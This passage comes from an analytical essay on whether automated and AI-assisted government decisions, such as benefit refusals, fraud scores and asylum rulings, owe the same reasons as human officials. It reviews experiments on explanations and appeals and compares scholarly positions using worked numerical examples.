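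This could explain the German results. People who see Meyer's signature under a refusal without reasons may imagine a sensible official weighing the case. If they know that a machine decided, they have no official to imagine, so the written reasons make more difference. Henning and Langenbach did not test this explanation, but it fits their figures.

If it is right, part of the human advantage rests on a mistake. Parent A may imagine how a caseworker thought about the night attacks, but would probably not guess that another caseworker in the same office approves 50% more claims. The mistake may be assuming that a human decision needs less explanation, and distrust of the machine may still be reasonable.

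### When honest reasons lower the rating

An explanation can make a decision seem more or less fair, depending on what it reveals. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes a study in which perceived fairness fell when an explanation helped people see that an algorithm had distributed something unevenly, and rose when it helped them see that everyone had benefited equally. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged a hiring decision less fair when the explanation revealed discrimination than when they received no explanation.

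In these cases the lower rating means that the explanation worked. If Parent A learned from a letter that their postcode had counted against them, they would rightly think less of the decision. An authority that adjusted its letters to raise satisfaction would soon stop mentioning the postcode.

The form of an explanation also affects which problems people notice. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) tested four kinds of explanation with more than 160 online workers. Some kinds were better at exposing unfairness throughout a model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. Participants' existing views about algorithms also influenced their reactions, so applicants may react differently to the same letter.

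### Fewer appeals are not always good news

According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

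On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the process, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Giving reasons is partly meant to make people feel respected, and that feeling accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

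The release presents the lower intention to appeal as a benefit. It is one if the ruling was right, because someone who understands why they lost can avoid months of pointless litigation. But if the ruling was wrong, the explanation has discouraged a good appeal, and these averages do not separate right rulings from wrong ones.

Suppose a municipality refuses 1,000 claims, 800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly. With its usual letter, 30 per cent of each group appeals, and the appeals board decides every appeal correctly. The municipality then tries a more persuasive letter that halves appeals in both groups. A third letter sets out the facts so plainly that people can tell whether the municipality got them right.

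| Letter | Appeals against correct refusals | Appeals against wrong refusals | Wrong refusals left standing | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 240 | 60 | 140 | 20% |
| Persuasive | 120 | 30 | 170 | 20% |
| Easy to check | 80 | 100 | 100 | 56% |

With the persuasive letter, 30 more families would go without money they are owed, but the municipality's figures would look good. Satisfaction would rise, appeals would fall from 300 to 150, and the share that succeed would stay at 20 per cent. With the third letter, appeals would also fall, to 180, but the share that succeed would nearly triple, which a manager could take as a sign that the caseworkers had got worse.

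To tell these letters apart, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of unappealed refusals, because a municipality that looks only at appeals learns nothing about the people its letters persuaded not to appeal.

Recipients cannot be relied on to demand the third letter themselves. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between imaginary hiring systems with different features and error rates. Participants valued explanations and appeals about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. People evidently want these things for other reasons too, such as being treated decently, so their approval is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps to correct errors.

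### Can people tell a good reason from a bad one?

The third letter works only if people who were wrongly refused can tell that they were. Experiments on AI advice give some reason to doubt that they can. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge 20 cases each, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and some also read an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

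The explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, though Marusich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people with no previous experience of AI. They chose an answer, then saw a different suggestion from the AI. When the AI explained its suggestion in writing, they switched to it 76.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and 73.3 per cent of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. If applicants respond to refusals in the same way, a well-written letter will discourage sound appeals almost as often as hopeless ones.

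Parent A has an advantage over these participants, who had no personal knowledge of the cases. A parent who was awake for ten night attacks knows that "two" is wrong, however well the letter is written. But like Kémy Adé, Parent A can check only the facts of their own life this way, not the law or the model.

### What would help someone contest a decision?

People need more than an explanation to contest a decision. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions to policymakers, they must know that a decision has been made and that they can contest it, learn enough about it to judge whether they should, and then reach a reviewer. The explanation helps them judge whether to contest the decision and can also supply the grounds for the challenge.

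Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish explanations that help people contest a decision from advice on how to succeed next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have been enough can find one, while an applicant who learns that they would have been interviewed if they were white has grounds for a complaint. Complaints often rest on facts a person cannot change, so a single counterfactual explanation will rarely serve both purposes. Advice on how to succeed next time also assumes that the refusal was correct.

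Caputo suggests using AI to write individual refusal letters that tell people what evidence they would need to win on appeal. This would help a parent who had forgotten to send a specialist's report. But it could mislead a parent whose report the authority had received but overlooked into getting another report instead of pointing out the mistake. Also listing the documents the authority had relied on would reduce that risk.

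Huang and Grote also distinguish between information that justifies reviewing a decision and information that justifies reversing it. They think an explanation need only provide the first to be useful, which seems right for a layperson. Parent A should not have to prove that the municipality was wrong to get the file reviewed.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would justify reversing a decision. They argue that standard machine explanations can at most show that a model makes mistakes on cases similar to the applicant's. If a model gave a child a higher score for having fewer night attacks, the model would be flawed, but the decision to refuse that child could still be correct.

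They identify three stronger kinds of evidence. The first is a factual error whose correction changes the result, such as a miscount of attacks. The second is a further fact that outweighs the rest, such as a specialist's warning that the child must not be left alone at night. The third is disagreement between models that the data support equally well. Two such models that disagree about Parent A are rather like the strict and generous caseworkers, except that an authority can run both models on every claim.

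Applicants can often supply the first two kinds themselves if the letter states which facts the authority used, but they could not discover the third without the authority's help. Freiesleben and colleagues also take the decision-maker's standards as given. Their approach therefore does not help someone who accepts all the facts but argues that two attacks a year are enough to make an illness "serious", because that person needs a legal explanation.

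*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) objects that relying on a right to explanation leaves applicants to find problems themselves. Disclosing a model's inputs and weights may not reveal that it is biased, and individuals rarely have the means to find out how a system treats other people.

Researchers have seldom tested whether explanations lead to successful challenges. Yurrita (2023) observes in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that most studies of perceived fairness examine explanations separately from the right to contest. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evidence on AI in the justice system, found that evaluations cover efficiency well but give too little attention to fairness, comprehension and people's experience.

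### What imaginary refusals leave out

The participants in the German and Dublin studies lost nothing from the decisions, because they were judging letters about a stranger or an imagined lawsuit. They could react to how a reason sounded, but they had no way of knowing whether the stated facts were true, so they could not recognise a false reason the way Parent A might.

Participants also had to read the letters, because Henning and Langenbach excluded anyone who failed simple questions, such as which city the asylum seeker's sister lived in. A tired parent who opens a real refusal may stop at the first line, so the quality of the second paragraph would make no difference.

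Having something at stake could make a decision seem either more or less fair. In the German experiment, people with children rated the daycare refusal slightly less fair than people without children did, by about 0.15 points. But people with experience of how daycare places are allocated, or who were close to someone with that experience, rated it about 0.2 points fairer than others did. Neither group had just been refused a place, and people who have just been refused one may care far more about the result than about the explanation.

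Saying you would appeal is also much easier than appealing. An asylum seeker might fear that complaining would harm their case, and a parent might not want to annoy a caseworker they depend on for other help. Real applicants face forms and deadlines, and some need a lawyer they cannot afford. The averages of 4 and 5 out of 7 in the Dublin study therefore do not show how many people would appeal, or whether those with the best cases would be the ones to do so.

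## Should machines owe the same reasons as officials, more, or fewer?

Applicants who are tired, short of money or wary of their caseworker will rarely find out on their own how a decision was made, so they depend on what the authority must tell them. Scholars have defended four answers for decisions that machines make or prepare: the same reasons an official would owe, more reasons, fewer, or reasons of a different kind. They disagree partly because they compare machines with different people. A program that decides 100,000 claims resembles a caseworker in some ways and someone who writes regulations in others.

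### The same reasons

Slosser developed the case for the human standard with Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt. In premises, it runs like this:

1. People need reasons so that they can understand a decision, challenge it and have a court review it.
2. A legal explanation meets these needs. A description of neurons or model weights does not, because it fails to connect the facts to the law.
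3. European administrative law already requires a legal explanation, and its minimum is high enough that nobody is worse off if the authority used a black box.
4. Authorities should therefore meet the same minimum, whoever or whatever produced the decision.

Olsen and colleagues add that this keeps the authority fully responsible, since it must answer questions about the decision in ordinary language. They think a heavier duty should depend on how deeply a decision affects someone and how much discretion it involves, not on the process behind it. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) likewise stress in *Evolving AI-based automation* that the requirements of legality and accountability still apply as the technology changes.

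To keep machine-written reasons at the human level, Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine could count as thinking if a judge, typing questions to a machine and a person in separate rooms, could not tell which was which. The administrative version has five steps:

1. The authority gives the same file to a caseworker and to a system that has learned from past decisions.
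2. Each produces a draft decision.
3. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing where each came from.
4. The official picks the draft that decides and explains the case more convincingly, finalises it and signs.
5. The signed decision joins the data from which the system learns.

The authority may use the system only while a human cannot immediately tell its drafts from a caseworker's. The last step keeps the system up to date, for example when doctors start to diagnose a childhood disability differently. In a variant that needs only one draft per file, the authority randomly divides the files between the system and caseworkers, and a senior official finalises all the drafts.

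Two drafts cost more than one, so an authority would probably run the full test on a sample. It would learn most from files where the two drafts reach different outcomes. If the outcomes match in 900 of 1,000 files, the other 100 are probably the close cases. But the test cannot reveal mistakes that the system learned from the caseworkers. If both drafts ignore night attacks, the official has to choose between two drafts with the same mistake. Convincing writing also helps a draft pass, and language models now produce it easily, so passing is weaker evidence of quality than it would have been when few programs could write a decent draft.

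John Zerilli and three colleagues defend a similar standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They cite evidence that people cannot reliably report the mental processes behind their decisions. Societies still accept people's practical reasons, the considerations that justify an action. They conclude that anyone who demands a machine's inner workings is holding it to a standard that no official meets.

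Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that behaviour can be explained through physics, through design, or through beliefs and desires, the last of which he called the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her behaviour without an account of her brain chemistry. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of machines at a comparable level, such as how much a driver's age and night-time trips counted in an insurance quote. They support a right to explanation and dispute only its form. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 opposed any AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. In their view, this could keep powerful systems out of the fields where they would do most good.

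A problem for both arguments is that a competent drafter can justify either outcome in a close case. Parent A's file would support a refusal, because medicine controls the asthma and the child attends school. It would also support an approval, because the attacks come without warning and the parent has missed a day's work for each one. A language model could write both letters in a minute without a false statement in either. If legal sufficiency were the whole test, the municipality could decide by drawing lots, as Allerød did for its hot-dog pitch, and still send a letter that passed.

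Caseworkers can do this too, as defenders of the human standard can reply, but Olsen and colleagues themselves say that Danish reasons must be truthful. A caseworker can meet that requirement by reporting what they weighed. If a model produced the outcome, somebody needs evidence of what influenced it, and the text of the letter cannot provide that. In the hybrid systems that Olsen and colleagues favour, the letter could instead report the signing official's own considerations, provided the official has really weighed the file. The same duty can therefore require different evidence for a machine's decision than for a person's.

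### More reasons

Zerilli and colleagues would accept stricter standards for machines where machines could do much better than people, but they knew of nobody who had argued that machines could do much better on transparency. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) make that argument in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and call it the argument from determination.

Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 Max reported the wrong angle, and the stability software pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and desires, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That account leaves out the important fault, which was a design that relied heavily on one sensor. The argument has four steps:

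1. An algorithm's design determines its output, and sometimes only an account of the design reveals what went wrong.
2. Consequential decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, as Zerilli and colleagues agree.
3. Engineers can often explain an algorithm's design, while nobody can yet explain most human decisions from the wiring of the brain.
4. People can also change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain, which makes them more responsible for what it does.

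Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines should meet a higher standard by default, though other considerations can outweigh it, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque system that could achieve a breakthrough. They consider the objection that design also matters in explaining what people do. For example, a neurological disorder can explain someone's involuntary swearing better than any intention does. They reply that such explanations are seldom available for people.

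The argument also applies well to benefits. Suppose a scanner drops a page from the hospital's notes and the system then refuses Parent A. The reason "The system found no record of night attacks" would be true, but the fault lies in a design that treats a missing page as evidence that the child is healthy.

The other argument in the paper concerns "proper black boxes". According to Dennett, it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system only if this helps to predict its behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs. One feature that decides the result might be

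x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. Other software could approximate it in ordinary words, but nobody could verify that the approximation was faithful. Only an explanation of the design remains, so they conclude that such systems need a different standard from people.

This conclusion is of little use to Parent A, because a description of a network's architecture is no easier to contest than the formula. If an authority cannot explain a system in terms relevant to the case, it would make more sense to stop using it for such decisions, which was the Houston judge's view of teachers' scores that nobody could check. It is unclear how many current systems are black boxes in this sense. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations helped observers predict the models' answers to similar questions,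 which is the kind of success Dennett had in mind.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from it. Hill does not dispute the comparison, but argues that the hidden processes might be more dangerous in AI. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so what they hide is fairly stable, uniform and safe, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals.

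Hill does not regard a stricter demand on AI as a double standard, because people would be right to distrust a new kind of human whose mind was as changeable and varied as an AI's. Hill's extreme example is the fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips while following its instructions, which no official would do, however obscure their motives. A more ordinary worry is that AI will create new forms of racism and new ways to hide them, while people will go on being racist in predictable ways.

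Asylum officers in the same office decide so differently that it is hard to call human decision-making uniform. Hill could answer that lawyers at least know what to look for in a harsh officer. Few would think to check whether formal writing had helped a loan application, as Arcuschin and colleagues found it did with two models. Hill's contrast is weaker on stability, because a model with fixed weights may be more consistent from year to year than an official, at least until the supplier replaces it. Authorities therefore have good reason to test for unfamiliar influences, especially after an update.

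### One error in 100,000 files

The argument from scale is that a machine repeats its mistakes. Suppose a caseworker decides 400 claims a year and wrongly believes that asthma can never be "serious". If that belief settles 5 per cent of the claims, twenty families a year lose money they are owed. If a programmer writes the same belief into software that decides 100,000 claims, 5,000 families lose out.

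The comparison is slightly unfair, because without the software the authority would need 250 caseworkers. If each had a different misconception that affected 5 per cent of their files, they would also make 5,000 mistakes. But those mistakes would affect different kinds of families, and a parent of a child with asthma might get a better-informed caseworker or know somebody who had. The faulty rule excludes every such family, so none of them can point to a neighbour who succeeded. The rule is also easier to fix, since one correction helps all 5,000 families.

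Scale also affects how much investigation is worthwhile. If it takes 200 hours to find the cause of an error, that is ten hours for each family the single caseworker refused, but less than two and a half minutes for each family refused under the rule. This justifies investigating the rule much more thoroughly, though not necessarily writing each parent a longer letter.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale makes machines special, since a supreme court's rulings can bind a whole country. They think the stakes should set the standard for people and machines alike. This is a fair reply, but their standard largely supports asking more of software that decides many cases, because a rule applied to 100,000 files has the stakes of a regulation. Many legal systems require regulators to consult the public and justify their choices, and the Arkansas court in *Ledgerwood* applied such a requirement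 to a care algorithm. An authority may therefore owe more justification for its software than for one caseworker's decision, and about as much as for any other general rule.

### Who answers for the reasons?

Another argument for a heavier duty is that nobody has to answer for a machine's reasons. A caseworker who gives Parent A a bad reason may have to defend it, and can lose a promotion or a job. Zerilli and colleagues answer that such penalties exist because human motives can lead people astray. Since a machine has no such motives, they see penalties as a way to bring people up to its standard. But their answer leaves out the people who choose, instruct and pay for the machine. A manager who wants to save money could raise the score needed for approval, and no caseworker would be in a position to object.

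People who give a reason also tend to stick to it. In a follow-up to the choice-blindness experiments, participants who had unwittingly accepted a reversed political opinion often still held it a week later, especially if they had argued for it. A caseworker who tells Parent A that two attacks are too few may therefore apply that threshold to the next family, even if it played no part in the original decision. Software that explains a model's decision afterwards does not change how the model decides later cases. An authority could try to imitate the effect by giving a language model earlier letters to follow, but would have to test whether this worked.

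Machines are also easier to examine, since an auditor can rerun a file as often as needed. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people have a right to privacy that limits how closely anyone may scrutinise them, and that machines have no such right. On that view, software is not entitled to the protection that *Morgan* gives to officials' thinking. Zerilli and colleagues are right that extra detail can make an explanation worse, but an authority can test its system thoroughly and keep the results on file without putting them all in the letter.

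### Fewer reasons

The argument for a lighter duty is that giving reasons takes effort, which is worthwhile if the reasons expose mistakes or show how an official used discretion. Reasons for a routine decision on undisputed facts are unlikely to do either, so an authority that automates such decisions could reasonably leave them out. Germany's exemption for some automated notices reflects this view.

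At ten minutes each, individual reasons for 100,000 notices would take caseworkers almost 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. That workload is a better excuse for officials than for machines, because a program that has just calculated a benefit already has the figures and can print them with almost no extra work. A language model can write an individual paragraph quickly too, although checking it may take longer. Leaving out reasons because the facts are undisputed is also a problem, since an authority cannot know that nobody disputes a fact until it has told the person which fact it used.

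Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make a more principled objection in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that sometimes only an explanation can secure an important good, for instance by exposing an unjustified decision that would otherwise go unnoticed. But they consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support anything as weighty as a right. *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), a summary from MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, adds that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

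Even rare cases add up when an authority makes many decisions. If one refusal in every 200 were wrong in a way that only an explanation could expose, an authority that refused 100,000 claims without explanations would leave 500 people unable to discover the mistake. Nobody can identify those people in advance, so the authority can reach them only by explaining refusals as a general practice. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is stronger against expensive technical explanations, because the same money might expose more errors if spent on audits.

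Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* defends the right on broader grounds. People who live under hierarchical institutions have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means knowing enough about the rules to act and argue for themselves. Institutions can explain their rules without too much burden. On this view, Parent A benefits from an explanation even if the refusal was correct, because it helps the family plan.

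This debate is about explanations of algorithmic decisions. If Karlan and Kugelberg are right, Parent A has no special claim to an explanation of the model, but the municipality still owes the ordinary statement of reasons. Their argument is therefore stronger against requiring more reasons for automated decisions than it is for requiring fewer.

### Different reasons

Some scholars think the comparison with officials is too narrow. In a talk reported in Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023), Melanie Fink observed that duties to give reasons assume a human decision-maker and guard against known human flaws. If machines have other flaws, the same duty may not guard against them. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Michèle Finck found that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then a draft, filled the gaps in the EU's duty to give reasons when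 officials rely on AI.

One likely gap is that neither Article 296 nor the ordinary Danish duty makes clear whether officials who rely on a score must find out what produced it. Article 86 of the AI Act, which legislators added later, probably has no practical effect yet. Ferrari Zumbini compares national systems and concludes that automation transforms procedural guarantees rather than removing them or leaving them unchanged.

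In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) argues that people who demand explanations want something automated systems can hardly provide, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes instead. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, Taylor writes that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, which makes no more sense for an automated system than asking a cloud why it rained. That may be true of the model, but Parent A's refusal comes from a municipality, whose staff chose the model and can give reasons for relying on it.

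Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on for rules or individual decisions. The dossier would cover the system's role, the source of its data, its performance for different groups, its known failures, changes between versions, the people responsible and anything the supplier refuses to disclose. It would be part of the official record, so people could challenge a decision because of what the dossier omitted.

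An agency would also have to give notice of an update that materially changed the system's results, its reasoning or its treatment of particular groups. Caputo gives the example of a benefits model that is retrained to rely on medical evidence instead of work history. The approval rate might stay the same, but applicants would need to send different documents. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the system to a set standard, though a challenger could still point to a specific flaw. Caputo does not think explanations are enough on their own, because they may show only that an agency can give a plausible account of an output.

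American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. That is a manageable number of dossiers compared with the millions of disability claims decided each year, and one audit could serve many cases. Caputo concedes that the proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then just add paperwork.

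*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about whether the public accepts an authority's power as rightful. Where an authority cannot explain every decision, Abiri would accept substitutes. The authority could publish stable principles stating what the system is meant to do and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons in plain language when the consequences are serious, and offer people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed and get a proper response.

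Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish policies that constrain nobody. A study in China found that orderly legal forms made power seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Public acceptance is therefore no better a test of published principles than of refusal letters.

Parent A cannot learn from a system-level account whether the system misread their file. The system might be right 97 per cent of the time, as its dossier reports, but Parent A could be among the other 3 per cent, and a judge who defers to the audit may be slower to believe that the system made a mistake. Caputo and Abiri can answer this objection because both keep individual explanations, Caputo for refused claims and Abiri for serious decisions. Their proposals are much easier to defend as additions to the letter than as replacements for it.

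### Three decisions

The four positions lead to quite different requirements in practice.

| Position | Benefit calculated by fixed rules | Fraud-risk score | Asylum refusal drafted by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Facts, rule and calculation | Often nothing until a decision follows | Full reasons that address the applicant's evidence |
| More | Also the code or a log of the checks | Factors behind the score and a way to test them | Also the model's role and the results of reruns |
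| Fewer | Standard notice | Nothing | Standard notice |
| Different | Published rules and test cases | Error rates for different groups | Tests of the system across types of claim |

Suppose a fixed-rule program pays a housing benefit of 6,000 kroner a month, less 20 per cent of any income above 10,000 kroner. Someone who earns 14,000 kroner receives 6,000 − 0.2 × 4,000 = 5,200 kroner. A notice that gives the income, the rule and the calculation meets the standard for human officials and is also a complete causal explanation. Published code would add little for the recipient, though an organisation like Civio could compare it with the statute. The notice could leave out prose without harm, but without the income figure the recipient could not spot the most likely error. The notice should also state any assumption behind the figures, as Robodebt showed.

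The human standard works badly for the fraud-risk score. A caseworker who picks a file for inspection on a hunch usually owes nobody reasons, because an inspection does not yet settle anyone's rights. If the same standard applies to software, people may never learn that a score singled them out. Suppose a system flags 5,000 of 100,000 claimants, and 600 of those flagged have committed fraud. Of the 4,400 innocent people flagged, 2,000 belong to a minority of 20,000 claimants and 2,400 to the remaining 80,000, so the system wrongly flags 10 per cent of the minority and 3 per cent of everyone else. A table of error rates would show this difference, which nobody could detect from an individual letter.

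Telling claimants which factors raised their fraud-risk score would let an innocent person explain a shared address, but it could also teach fraudsters what to avoid. Confidential tests by an outside auditor would reduce that risk, though they would not correct the mistake about the address. If the authority stops a benefit, it has made an administrative decision and owes full reasons. Those reasons have to come from what officials found by investigating, since a high score is not evidence that a particular person committed fraud.

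There is almost no reason to hold machines to a lighter duty in the asylum case, where the consequences are grave and much depends on judgement. The human standard requires a letter that deals with the applicant's own account, and a language model can write one. The administrative Turing test would help, because a caseworker would also work through the file and the senior official would notice if the drafts disagreed. But the applicant would see only the draft the official chose.

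Rerunning the model on the same file could reveal a near-even split that neither the letter nor the test would show. Suppose an auditor runs the file 30 times, and the model drafts a refusal 17 times and a grant of asylum 13 times. The refusal that the applicant receives might be well argued and satisfy *Porter*, yet give no hint of this split. Human officials disagree at least as widely about some claims, but nobody can run one official 30 times to identify them. The split would give the authority a good reason to set the draft aside and have an official decide from the evidence, though it would not establish whether the applicant should receive asylum.
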